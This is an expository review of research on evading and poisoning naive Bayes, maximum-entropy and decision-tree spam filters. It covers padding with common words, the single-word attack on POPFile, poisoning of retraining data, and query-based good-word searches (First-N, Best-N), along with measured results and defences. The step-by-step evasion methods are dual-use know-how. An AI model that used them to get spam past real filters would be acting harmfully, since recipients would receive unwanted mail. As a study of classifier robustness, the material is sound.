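# Causative and exploratory attacks on naive Bayes and decision-tree spam filters

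## How naive Bayes and decision-tree spam filters learn and decide

A spam filter sorts incoming email into messages the recipient wants, called ham, and unsolicited bulk mail, called spam. In the 1990s most filters relied on hand-written patterns, such as a rule to block any message containing the phrase "be over 21". A learning filter instead starts with a collection of messages that someone has sorted into ham and spam. It counts what each group contains and uses the counts to classify new mail. Two learning methods recur in research on attacking these filters. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence of individual words, and decision trees sort messages through a series of yes-or-no tests.

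Mehran Sahami and colleagues proposed the naive Bayes filter in 1998. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) tested the method on 1,099 personal messages and found it far superior to the 58 keyword patterns in Microsoft Outlook 2000, which caught 53% of the spam. The idea reached open-source programmers in 2002 through *A Plan for Spam*, an essay by the programmer Paul Graham, who reported missing fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 while blocking no legitimate mail.

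A spam filter can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is legitimate email (ham) that the filter classifies as spam, and a false negative is spam that it classifies as ham. The false positive rate is the share of all ham that the filter blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of all spam that it lets through.

### Naive Bayes as a sum of weights

A filter first cuts a message into tokens. A token is a word or other string that the filter counts as one feature, and it may come from the body, the subject line or the technical headers. The filter then needs the odds that a message with these tokens is spam. Bayes' theorem gives them as a product of two ratios:

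P(spam | message) / P(ham | message) = [P(spam) / P(ham)] × [P(message | spam) / P(message | ham)]

The first ratio, the prior odds, reflects how much of the incoming mail is spam. Nobody can estimate the second ratio directly, because almost every message is a combination of words that has never occurred before. The "naive" step is to assume that, within spam and within ham, each token occurs independently of the others. The probability of the whole message then becomes a product of token probabilities, which the filter can estimate by counting. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

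score = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σ log [P(w | spam) / P(w | ham)]

Each term in the sum is the weight of one token w. Tokens more common in spam have positive weights and tokens more common in ham have negative ones. If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter classifies the message as spam. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) points out that the trained filter amounts to a list of weights and a threshold. The independence assumption is false, since a message that mentions one drug is more likely to mention another, but the classifier still works surprisingly well.

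Suppose a filter trains on 100 spam and 100 ham messages, uses equal priors and a threshold of 0, and ignores words that are absent from a message. Three words occur as follows.

| Token | Spam messages containing it | Ham messages containing it | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| refill | 30 | 1 | +3.40 |
| meeting | 2 | 40 | −3.00 |
| invoice | 5 | 20 | −1.39 |

The weight of "refill" is the logarithm of 0.30/0.01, so a message with no other known words scores +3.40 and counts as spam. Adding "invoice" lowers the score to +2.01, which is still spam. Adding "meeting" as well lowers it to about −1, and the filter delivers the message, because it simply adds the words' weights without considering whether the words belong together.

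Some versions of naive Bayes also count a word's absence as evidence. In the example, the absence of "meeting" would add log(0.98/0.60), or +0.49, because spam lacks the word more often than ham does. The raw formula gives an infinite weight to tokens that have appeared in only one class. Real filters usually correct this with smoothing, which pulls estimates based on few messages towards a neutral value.

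### Where to put the threshold

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, so the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each error does. For most people, false positives are much worse. A spam message in the inbox takes a moment to delete, but the recipient may never discover a lost job offer or bid because they do not know to look for it.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues put a number on the difference. If blocking one ham message costs λ times as much as letting one spam message through, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed λ. They considered three situations:

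- λ = 999, for a filter that deletes what it blocks. The message must be spam with a probability above 99.9%.
- λ = 9, for a filter that returns a blocked message and asks the sender to post it again to a private address. The required probability is 90%.
- λ = 1, for the same arrangement when the recipient does not mind the sender's extra work. The required probability is 50%.

On the log scale these thresholds are 6.91, 2.20 and 0. The message containing only "refill" scores +3.40, so the filter blocks it under the second and third settings and delivers it under the first. The message with "refill" and "invoice" scores +2.01, so the filter blocks it only under the third. A higher threshold makes the filter less likely to block ham, but it also reduces the ham-like evidence a spammer has to add. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* concluded that at λ = 999 the filter was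 not viable, despite catching a high share of spam, and that it needed some safety net for blocked mail.

### The SpamBayes variant

SpamBayes is an open-source filter that Tim Peters and other Python programmers began in August 2002, days after Graham's essay. It became the main target of the early experiments with corrupted training mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues note in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use the same learning method as SpamBayes, and that the three differ mainly in how they split mail into tokens.

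The project started with Graham's method of combining word probabilities but soon ran into a problem. Almost every message scored close to 0 or close to 1, including the ones the filter got wrong, according to Anthony in *Background Reading*, the project's account of its own mathematics. The project switched to a method from Gary Robinson, who explains the reasoning in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (2003).

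It begins with a score for each token. Let b(w) be the share of spam training messages that contain token w, and g(w) the share of ham training messages that contain it. Then

p(w) = b(w) / (b(w) + g(w))

The logarithm of p(w)/(1 − p(w)) equals the weight in the table above, so p(w) expresses the naive Bayes evidence on a different scale. Because p(w) is calculated from shares instead of raw counts, receiving mostly spam does not by itself bias a person's filter towards spam.

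The raw score is unreliable for rare tokens. A word that has occurred in one spam message and nowhere else gets p(w) = 1, as if it could never occur in ham. Robinson therefore mixes the raw score with a prior guess x, to which he gives the strength of s imaginary messages. If n(w) training messages contain the token, the smoothed score is

f(w) = [s·x + n(w)·p(w)] / [s + n(w)]

Peters (2002), in the code change *spambayes Options.py*, recorded the SpamBayes defaults as x = 0.5 and s = 0.45. With these values, the word seen once, in spam, scores 0.84. In the invented training set, "refill" scores 0.96, "meeting" 0.05 and "invoice" 0.21, all close to their raw values because each word has occurred in dozens of messages.

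To classify a message, SpamBayes discards every token whose score lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and keeps at most 150 of the rest, choosing those furthest from 0.5. A word that was not in the training data scores exactly 0.5, so it is ignored. The filter's developers intended this, or at least understood the benefit. Peters (2003), in *Back to language issue (long)*, warned that counting such words would create an exploitable weakness and observed that gibberish had no effect on the existing filter's score.

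The remaining tokens go into a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate significance tests. Suppose k tokens remain. If their scores were independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, then −2 Σ ln f(w) would follow a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Writing F for the cumulative distribution function of that distribution, SpamBayes computes

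H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln (1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

H is close to 0 when the message contains many ham-like tokens, because the logarithm of a score near 0 is a large negative number. Scores near 1 barely change H, so the second line repeats the test with every score reversed. S is then close to 0 when the message contains many spam-like tokens. (The project's documentation swaps the two letters.) The final score I is near 1 for spam and near 0 for ham. When both kinds of evidence are strong, H and S are both small and I is near 0.5. Robinson's example is a friend who forwards a spam message during a conversation about spam.

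The filter labels a message by comparing I with two thresholds. Nelson and colleagues give the defaults as 0.15 and 0.9. A message scoring up to 0.15 is ham, one above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is "unsure". The project's own FAQ (SpamBayes, 2009) gives the lower default as 0.2, but the difference does not affect any of the messages below, which use the three invented tokens.

| Tokens in the message | Naive Bayes score | Naive Bayes label | SpamBayes score I | SpamBayes label |
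|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| refill | +3.4 | spam | 0.96 | spam |
| refill, invoice | +2.0 | spam | 0.69 | unsure |
| refill, meeting | +0.4 | spam | 0.52 | unsure |
| refill, meeting, invoice | −1.0 | ham | 0.43 | unsure |
| meeting, invoice | −4.4 | ham | 0.05 | ham |

The unsure range runs from 0.15 or 0.2 up to 0.9, so it is much wider on the spam side of 0.5. *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes* (Meyer, 2005) attributes this asymmetry to an aversion to false positives. Meyer reports that in ordinary use between 1% and 5% of messages end up as unsure, and most users see no false positives, because the ham that a two-way filter would have blocked goes into the unsure folder. Users can check that small folder instead of the whole spam folder. If an attack makes the filter label a large share of ham as unsure, the user has to read through it all again, so Nelson and colleagues treat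 ham labelled unsure as nearly as bad as ham labelled spam.

### Decision trees and ensembles

A decision tree first tests one feature of a message, such as whether it contains "meeting". The message follows one of two branches depending on the result, and the testing continues until it reaches a leaf. The leaf has the majority label of the training messages that reached it.

The learning algorithm has to choose the tests. A common criterion is Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group of messages is. If a share p of the group is spam, the impurity is

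G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

The Gini impurity of a group of messages is the chance that two messages drawn at random from it, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is 0 for a group of one class and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. At each step the tree-building algorithm tries the available features and, for numerical features, the possible cut points. It computes the impurity of the two groups each split would produce, averages the two values weighted by group size, and keeps the split with the lowest average. It repeats this inside each group until the group is pure or too small to divide, or the tree reaches a set depth.

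In the same 200 invented messages, the impurity before any split is 0.5. Splitting on "meeting" gives one group with 2 spam and 40 ham and another with 98 spam and 60 ham, for an average impurity of 0.391. Splitting on "refill" gives 0.420 and on "invoice" 0.474. So "meeting" becomes the first test, even though "refill" has the larger naive Bayes weight. The messages containing "refill" are more nearly all of one class, but there are only 31 of them, compared with 42 containing "meeting".

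Suppose the tree stops at the "meeting" branch, where 40 of 42 messages are ham. It then classifies every message containing that word as ham, whatever else the message contains, so a message with both "refill" and "meeting" gets through, though naive Bayes would have blocked it. Adding "invoice" to a message has no effect unless a test on the message's path checks for that word. In naive Bayes every known word moves the score by a fixed amount, whereas in a tree a change matters only if it flips a test on the path, and one flipped test can reverse the verdict.

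A single tree also tends to overfit its training set, so practical systems usually combine many. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the training messages and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The trees then vote, or the forest averages their estimated probabilities. Boosting builds the trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and compares the sum of their outputs with a threshold. In both cases, an attacker who changes the result of a test in one tree affects only part of the combined output. But the same feature may appear in many trees, so an ensemble gives less protection the more its trees rely on the same few features.

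### Spambase

Many experiments on tree-based filters use Spambase, a dataset that staff at Hewlett-Packard Labs assembled in June and July 1999. Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues (1999), in *SPAM E-mail Database*, describe 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 (39.4%) are spam. The dataset holds no message text. Each email is a row of 57 numbers and a label:

- 48 word frequencies, each the percentage of the email's words that match a given word
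- 6 character frequencies, each the percentage of its characters that match a given character
- 3 measures of unbroken runs of capital letters: their average length, the longest, and the total

A tree trained on these features tests whether a frequency is above or below a threshold. Because the word features are percentages, adding text that contains none of the 48 words still changes them. If a 100-word email uses a listed word four times, that word's frequency is 4%, and adding 100 words of unrelated text lowers it to 2%.

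The ham in Spambase came from the work and personal mail of the people who built the dataset. The name "george" and the telephone area code "650" are signs of ham in it because the donor was George Forman, whose number began with 650. A filter that relies on such features has learned to recognise one office's mail. The documentation reports a typical error of about 7%. It also reports that filters of the time let 20–25% of the spam through when no false positives were allowed, a figure repeated on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999) page, which distributes the data.

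Spambase is convenient for comparing methods, and researchers have kept using it long after its mail stopped resembling current email. An attack on Spambase also changes only a row of numbers, so researchers can't tell from the dataset whether a spammer could write an email that has those numbers and still sells something.

### How a sender's mail becomes training data

Spam and legitimate mail both change over time, so a filter trained only once gets steadily worse. Operators therefore retrain on recent mail, which includes whatever strangers have sent.

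Spam filters get their training mail in different ways. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 500,000 messages from Hotmail, where volunteers labelled some of the mail they received, and they warn that users may mislabel messages by accident or out of malice. The SpamBayes plug-in for Outlook learns from messages that the user marks with its "Delete as Spam" and "Recover from Spam" buttons, and can also learn from messages that the user drags between folders. Nelson and colleagues consider an organisation that regularly retrains its filter, for example every week, on all the mail its staff receive, so anyone who knows a staff address can add messages to the training set.

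Training only on mistakes (false positives, false negatives and unsure messages) makes it harder for a sender to get attack messages into the training set. The SpamBayes project recommends this method, and Meyer reports that it had always outperformed training on everything in earlier tests. However, a sender can still get a message into the training set by writing one that the current filter cannot classify confidently. Careful labelling does not prevent this, because an attack message that is spam will be added with its correct label.

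A few such messages can change both filters. Suppose we add ten spam messages to the invented training set, each containing "meeting" but neither of the other two words, and keep the priors equal. The weight of "meeting" shrinks from −3.00 to −1.30. The score of a message with all three words rises from about −1 to +0.5, so the message no longer reaches the inbox. In the decision tree, "refill" replaces "meeting" as the best first split.

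Attacks on learning filters are either causative or exploratory. A causative attack, also called poisoning, changes what the filter learns by influencing its training data. An exploratory attack leaves the training data alone and exploits errors the trained filter already makes.

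## Padding spam with ordinary words, 2002 to 2006

Spammers responded to the first Bayesian filters by padding their messages with random dictionary words or passages from books. Graham had predicted in 2002 that they would need to make spam indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, and padding was an easy way to try. Padding is an exploratory attack when it lowers the spam score of the message it is in, and a causative attack when the filter later trains on that message as spam. People at the time called both "Bayesian poisoning", and much of their disagreement about whether it worked came from confusing the two.

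In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) expected padding to fail. His filter scored a message on only the fifteen tokens furthest from neutral, so no number of neutral words like "onion" could offset "viagra". Words ham-like enough to offset it, such as the names of friends, differed between recipients, and he thought spammers could not find them out. By the following summer, spammers were padding their messages with random words. Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam, because most of these words had never occurred in his mail and hardly affected the score.

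The practice spread quickly. Anthony Baxter, a SpamBayes developer, said in *Random Acts of Spamness* (Delio, 2004) that at least half the spam he looked at now contained a paragraph or two of random text, up from one or two messages a week. In *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, posted to a security mailing list, vogt (2004) described messages with two lines of advertising and twenty of random words that scored 70% and got through a Bayesian filter. Jonathan Zdziarski (2004), who wrote the DSPAM filter, replied in the same thread that the trick worked only on poorly written filters and made spam easier for better ones to identify.

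Companies that sold filters also disagreed about whether poisoning was effective. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that their opinions tracked their products. Postini and Cloudmark sold non-Bayesian systems and said poisoning worked, while Process Software sold a Bayesian one and said it had little effect. Cloudmark's chief scientist described padded spam getting past a filter, whereas Postini also claimed that when users corrected such a mistake, the filter would learn to treat good words as signs of spam and start blocking legitimate mail.

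### Getting a message through

John Graham-Cumming wrote POPFile, an open-source naive Bayes filter, and presented attacks on it at the 2004 MIT Spam Conference. The first attack added random words to a short spam message and used no information about what the filter had learned. The filter let through 0.04% of the modified messages.

The second attack used feedback from test messages, each containing random words and a web bug, a remote image that tells the sender the message arrived when the recipient's mail program displays the message and fetches the image. Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian system on the words from the messages that got through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter, including "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming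 had once attended a conference at a Marriott in Berkshire, and pointed out that the same words would not help against anyone else's filter. The attack worked but was impractical, because a spammer would have to repeat it for every recipient and it fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images.

Spammers also had easier ways to find personal words. Graham-Cumming (2004), in the same discussion, found that about 40% of the uncommon words near his email address on the web were "pure ham" to his filter. Peters had occasionally seen spammers reply to a recipient's post on a public mailing list and attach an advertisement, so that the spam contained the recipient's own words. Graham was therefore right that random words are weak evidence of ham, but too confident that spammers could not find better ones.

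Words that are common in everyone's mail might avoid the need for personal information altogether. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested this in 2004 against SpamBayes and CRM114, a filter that looks at sequences of words as well as single words. They drew 3,000 spam messages from SpamArchive.org and 3,000 ham messages from the SpamAssassin public collection. SpamBayes trained on all of them and CRM114 only on those it got wrong, as its documentation recommended. The attack message was a very short advertisement for a spyware remover, which both filters caught. Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 words to it, drawn either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words, and made 1,000 versions at each length. (They called the first method a dictionary attack, a name that later came to mean a kind of poisoning.)

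CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes did much worse, especially against common words. With 50 of them added, it labelled 984 of the 1,000 messages unsure and none ham, although Graham-Cumming's 2006 review says that 50 were enough to get spam past it. With 100 it labelled 943 ham, and with 200 it accepted them all. It took about four times as many random dictionary words to get a similar effect.

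The result surprised people on the SpamBayes developers' list, who expected common words to score between 0.4 and 0.6, where the filter ignores them. Epler (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, looked up the 100 most common English words in his own filter's database and found few that leaned more than slightly towards ham. However, he compared raw counts, whereas SpamBayes corrects for unequal numbers of spam and ham messages in its training data. "The" had occurred in 1,886 spam messages and 1,101 ham messages, which suggests that he had trained on much more spam than ham. If those counts reflect the size of the imbalance, "but", with 515 spam and 613 ham messages, would score about 0.33, and the filter would count it as evidence of ham.

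In the same thread, Meyer (2004) also objected that the ham and spam came from different collections, that the test message had almost no headers, and that Wittel and Wu had removed spam-like words from their list of common words. Meyer then reran the common-word test, first on the same public collections and then on a collection of his own mail. The table shows how many of 1,000 messages SpamBayes labelled spam, unsure and ham, in that order, after training on everything.

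| Words added | Random words, original test | Common words, original test | Common words, rerun on public mail | Common words, rerun on personal mail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 | 28 / 933 / 39 | 792 / 208 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 | 7 / 674 / 319 | 657 / 343 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 | 0 / 219 / 781 | 505 / 495 / 0 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 | 0 / 14 / 986 | 387 / 613 / 0 |
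| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 | 0 / 25 / 975 | 173 / 827 / 0 |

When the filter was trained on personal mail, none of the padded copies reached the inbox, though a large share landed in the unsure folder. Meyer used the same test message in both reruns, so the difference between them must come mostly from the training mail, not from missing headers. This fits Graham's argument that a filter trained on one person's mail is harder to fool.

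The amount of that mail the filter trained on also mattered, but the effect varied. Baxter blamed the success of random words on training on everything, and wrote on Slashdot that he now trained only on messages that did not score 0.0 or 1.0. A rough version of this method helped in the rerun on Meyer's own mail, where 719 messages with 100 added words stayed in the spam folder, up from 505. On the public collections it hurt, raising the number of spam messages accepted from 781 to 985.

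All these figures come from variations on a single advertisement, and Wittel and Wu called for a larger test. Their comparison cannot show why CRM114 withstood the attack, because the two filters differed in features, scoring and training. Lowd and Meek tested many more messages in 2005.

### Repeating one word

POPFile had a weakness that SpamBayes did not. POPFile counted every occurrence of a word, so a word that appeared ten times in a message changed the score ten times. It also used every token in a message, even those close to neutral, except for a list of very common words. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, showed that a spammer could exploit this with one slightly ham-like word.

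A real pharmacy advertisement that POPFile had classified as spam with a probability of 0.999829 was padded with 1,000 copies of the word "one". POPFile gave "one" a ham probability of 0.536 and a spam probability of 0.464. On the log scale, the original message scored +8.67, and each "one" added log(0.464/0.536), or −0.143. About 61 copies would have been enough for POPFile to classify the message as ham. A thousand copies brought the score to about −134, which agrees with the spam probability of 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹ that POPFile reported.

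Repeating a word such as "one" has no effect on a filter that checks only whether the word is present. DSPAM and SpamBayes both work this way, and SpamBayes would have discarded "one" anyway as too close to neutral. Padding with many different words can still work, as it did in Wittel and Wu's test.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming estimated that the attack would succeed between 50% and 80% of the time. That range is the share of common words that leaned towards ham in the databases of several long-time POPFile users, not a measured delivery rate. The worked example is a single message on one author's installation. The weakness was also easy to fix, and they suggested ignoring more common words, ignoring words close to neutral, or capping the number of times a word could count. With a cap of ten, "one" could have lowered the score by only 1.4.

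### What happens when the filter trains on the padding

Wittel and Wu retrained SpamBayes on the original advertisement, which helped slightly. With 100 common words added, the filter accepted 735 messages, down from 943. They did not retrain it on the padded versions, and they left the question of how that would affect false positives for later work.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd had already reported such an experiment in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004). They used Ling-spam, a public collection of 2,412 ham and 481 spam messages, and a naive Bayes filter that recorded only whether each word was present. They added words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English to every spam message, 100 in the body and two in the subject line, and left the ham unchanged. They trained the filter on nine-tenths of the collection and tested it on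 the rest, repeating this ten times so that every message was tested once.

The tests measured precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam, and recall, the share of all spam that the filter blocks. One version of the filter used every word, and the other kept only the more informative ones.

| Filter | Spam padded? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All words | No | 84.7% | 99.6% |
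| All words | Yes | 67.1% | 100% |
| Informative words only | No | 94.5% | 99.6% |
| Informative words only | Yes | 84.5% | 100% |

By these figures, the first filter went from blocking about 87 ham messages across the whole collection to blocking about 235, and the second went from about 28 to about 88. The ham had not changed, so the increase came entirely from what the filters had learned. Recall rose to 100%, so the padding did not help the spam get through.

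Both results follow from how padding changes the word weights. If a spammer draws 100 words from a list of 1,000, with repeats allowed, each word on the list has about a 9.5% chance of being added to a given message. Suppose a common word originally occurs in 2% of spam and 10% of ham, giving it a weight of log(0.02/0.10), or −1.61. After padding, it occurs in about 11.3% of spam, and its weight rises to +0.12. An ordinary message contains many such words, and each now provides less evidence that the message is ham. Padded spam contains even more of them, so the padding now helps the filter catch it.

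This is why both sides of the dispute had good evidence. Pitt (2004), writing on the SpamBayes list, expected common words to become neutral or even spam-like once enough padded spam had entered the training data, so he doubted that the attack would keep working. He was probably right about the spam, but the same change in the weights made the filter in the Ling-spam experiment block more legitimate mail.

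The experiment assumes a very successful attacker. Spam made up about 17% of the collection, and every spam message in both the training and test sets carried padding. Stern and colleagues acknowledged that this would require all the most active spammers to cooperate, and that any who refused would get more of their mail delivered. An established filter would also change slowly, because it had already learned from years of unpadded mail. They proposed defending the filter by pulling a word's score towards 0.5 if a stranger could easily guess that the recipient uses it. Ignoring common words would be easier, but in extreme cases it would leave the filter with only the headers.

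Far fewer messages were enough against POPFile. Guillion and Graham-Cumming chose a short legitimate email containing "thanks", "next" and "end", and sent three spam messages that each repeated one of those words 1,000 times. POPFile let all three through. Guillion and Graham-Cumming then marked them as spam, as a user would, and POPFile added 1,000 to each word's spam count and classified the legitimate email as spam. The probabilities they give here are identical to those for their earlier pharmacy advertisement, probably because of a printing error, so the size of the change is unknown. They had also picked the words to suit that email, and a spammer choosing common words at random would need many more messages.

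Training can also make a filter accept more spam. Graham-Cumming tested this on a naive Bayes filter that trained automatically on its own classifications. He sent it messages with the headers of real spam and a single random eight-letter word as the body. Each message added to the spam in the training data, so familiar spam words made up a smaller share of it and carried less weight. On his own mail (6,658 ham and 3,417 spam messages), the filter's catch rate fell from 99.8% to about 97%. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 pieces of spam delivered, and the filter became slightly better at recognising ham. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real, but "either impractical or defeatable".

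The developers of SpamAssassin took the threat to false positives more seriously. A SpamAssassin (2004) talk described a working attack in which spammers pad messages with conversational words and users then train the filter on those words as spam. Four years later, researchers used a much larger vocabulary to poison SpamBayes. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) noted how similar their method was to the one reported in 2004 and added that he had not seen spammers using it.

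## Good-word attacks with and without queries, 2005

In the 2004 experiments, researchers padded a few advertisements with words that anyone could guess. In 2005 Lowd and Meek measured this attack, which they called the good-word attack, against filters trained on half a million real messages. Some of their simulated spammers could test words on the filter first. A good word is a token that the filter treats as evidence of ham, which for naive Bayes means any word with a negative weight.

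The 500,000 training messages came from Hotmail volunteers and were sent before 1 May 2004. The test set held 10,000 messages from the following week, sent to different users. Each volunteer had labelled only a few messages, so Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everybody. It used the tokens in the subject and body and various properties of the headers. After they dropped features that occurred fewer than 10 times, just under 290,000 remained.

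They tested two kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, also called logistic regression. Both filters add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes sets each weight from that word's own counts, while maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together until the totals separate the labelled spam from the labelled ham as well as possible. Maximum entropy let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate.

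That rate was 10%, far more than most users would accept. Part of it came from volunteers who had labelled messages wrongly or disagreed about what counts as spam. Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5% and found the resulting filters easier to fool, as expected with a higher threshold. A filter set as cautiously as most people want would probably be fooled by fewer good words than the figures below suggest.

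### Counting an attack in words

Multiplying a filter's weights and threshold by the same positive number changes none of its decisions, so the raw weights of two filters are not comparable. Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then lowers this message's score by 1% of the reduction it needs to get through. If the weights of the added words sum to −1, the median message gets through along with every blocked message that scored lower, which together make up half of the spam that the filter was catching.

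The strength of a word list then depends on the average weight of its words. Dividing the required change in score by that average gives the number of words the spammer needs, so an average of −0.02 means 50 words. The word counts in the next two tables are estimates calculated this way, not counts from delivered messages.

### Guessing the good words

A spammer who gets no feedback from the filter has to guess which words to add. Lowd and Meek tried three methods, beginning with random dictionary words, which made messages look more like spam to the filters. About 132 of them raised a message's naive Bayes score by 1, which is how far the median blocked message already was above the threshold. The same increase took 555 words under maximum entropy. By 2004 most email was spam and a lot of it was padded with random words, so the filters had learned to treat an arbitrary dictionary word as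 weak evidence of spam.

The second method used the most frequent words in ordinary English. Spammers cannot easily get other people's legitimate mail, so Lowd and Meek took word frequencies from four public substitutes: Reuters news stories from 1987, written British English, spoken British English, and Usenet discussion group messages from 1992. The third method picked the words with the highest ratio of frequency in these sources to frequency in a public archive of recent spam. The table shows how many words would get half of the blocked spam through.

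| Source of ordinary English | Frequent words, naive Bayes | Frequent words, maximum entropy | Highest ratio, naive Bayes | Highest ratio, maximum entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Frequent words are a poor choice because most of them are frequent in spam too. The lists held 1,000 words each (865 for Usenet), and only one of the eight frequent-word figures is no larger than its list. The others hold only if the spammer could find more words just as good. Wittel and Wu had needed far fewer common words against SpamBayes the year before, but the filter they attacked had trained on much less mail.

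The ratio method works much better, especially against naive Bayes, because it compares a word's frequencies in spam and ham, much as naive Bayes does when it sets its weights. A spammer could compute those weights exactly from the filter's training mail, or estimate them roughly from news stories and archived spam.

In Lowd and Meek's summary, the attack needs 150 words or fewer against either filter. That figure uses the best of the four word sources for each filter, which a spammer without feedback could not identify. Each filter's best source was the other's worst. A spammer who used Reuters words against a maximum-entropy filter would need 735 of them.

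### Asking the filter

A spammer with an account on the same mail service as the targets can send test messages, called queries, to that account and see which ones arrive. Graham-Cumming's web-bug experiment had worked on this principle, but messages that the filter blocked provided little information. Lowd and Meek designed queries that are informative whether or not the filter blocks them. Everyone at their simulated Hotmail shared a filter, so words that worked on one account would work on all of them.

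The attack starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks. The spammer changes the accepted message one word at a time, first removing the words that do not occur in the blocked message and then adding the blocked message's words, and queries the filter after each change. At some point the filter's answer changes from ham to spam. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on opposite sides of the threshold, usually very close to it.

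The attacker can now use the barely blocked version to test other words. If it scores 0.01 above the threshold, adding any word with a weight of −0.01 or lower gets it accepted, so one query shows whether a word's weight is low enough. The First-N attack tests dictionary words this way until it has found N good words.

This fails if the two versions differ by a word with a very large weight. In the three-word example from the first section, a spammer who starts with "meeting, invoice" and "refill" ends up with an empty message and one that contains only "refill". The second scores +3.40, and even adding "meeting" is not enough to get it past the filter. Lowd and Meek found such failures rare with a realistic number of features, and the spammer can start again from another pair of messages.

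First-N finds good words but does not rank them. The Best-N attack does, using spam-like words as weights on a balance:

1. Add each dictionary word to the barely accepted message. The ones that get it blocked are spam-like.
2. Put one spam-like word into the barely blocked message, then add each good word in turn. If the filter accepts the result, the good word outweighs the spam-like one.
3. If more than N good words pass, discard the ones that failed. If fewer pass, keep them all and look for the rest among the ones that failed.
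4. Repeat with another spam-like word until N words remain, or until ten spam-like words in a row have changed nothing. In that case, fill the empty places at random from the words still in play.

Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times against each filter, using a dictionary of 23,000 words. The next table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of queries in brackets.

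| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best guess without queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Best-N halves the number of words needed against naive Bayes but uses about twenty times as many queries. Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages delivered, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A spammer could also use fewer queries by testing only the words with the highest and lowest frequency ratios.

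Graham-Cumming wrote in 2006 that such attacks are trivial to defeat by denying spammers all feedback, such as non-delivery reports, mail server error messages and web bugs. This advice is sound for a company's private filter but helps a public mail service much less, because anyone can open an account there and check the inbox.

### Why the more accurate filter was easier to fool

Maximum entropy caught more spam than naive Bayes, but adding nine well-chosen words was enough to get half of the spam it blocked past it. This was because a few words had extreme weights. A typical good word carried about the same weight in both filters, −0.023 under maximum entropy and −0.024 under naive Bayes. But the strongest ham feature had a weight of −0.63 under maximum entropy, enough to cover 63% of the distance to being classified as ham by itself, compared with −0.13 under naive Bayes. An attacker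 can find these extreme words with queries but seldom by guessing, which is why naive Bayes was, if anything, the easier target without queries.

The independence assumption, although false, probably protects naive Bayes here. Spam-like words tend to occur together, and naive Bayes counts each one as separate evidence, so a typical spam message gets a large total from many small contributions. A few good words barely change that total. Maximum entropy accounts for this overlap and can put heavy weight on the few words that best separate the classes.

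Lowd and Meek tested a second maximum-entropy filter, trained with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attacks on it needed 60% to 100% more words than attacks on the first, but still fewer than attacks on naive Bayes. A heavier penalty might have helped further but reduced accuracy on ordinary mail.

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) later supported this idea with a result from robust optimisation. Against an attacker limited in how many words they can change, the best penalty is one on the single largest weight, which pushes all the weights towards the same modest size. In a test on spam from 2007, with 200 word features, the filter trained this way lost accuracy more slowly than the others as the attacker changed more words.

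Lowd and Meek measure evenness as the average size of a filter's weights divided by the largest, so a filter with equal weights scores 1. In their summary figures, naive Bayes scores between 0.18 and 0.34, counting only features with non-zero weights, and maximum entropy scores about 0.03.

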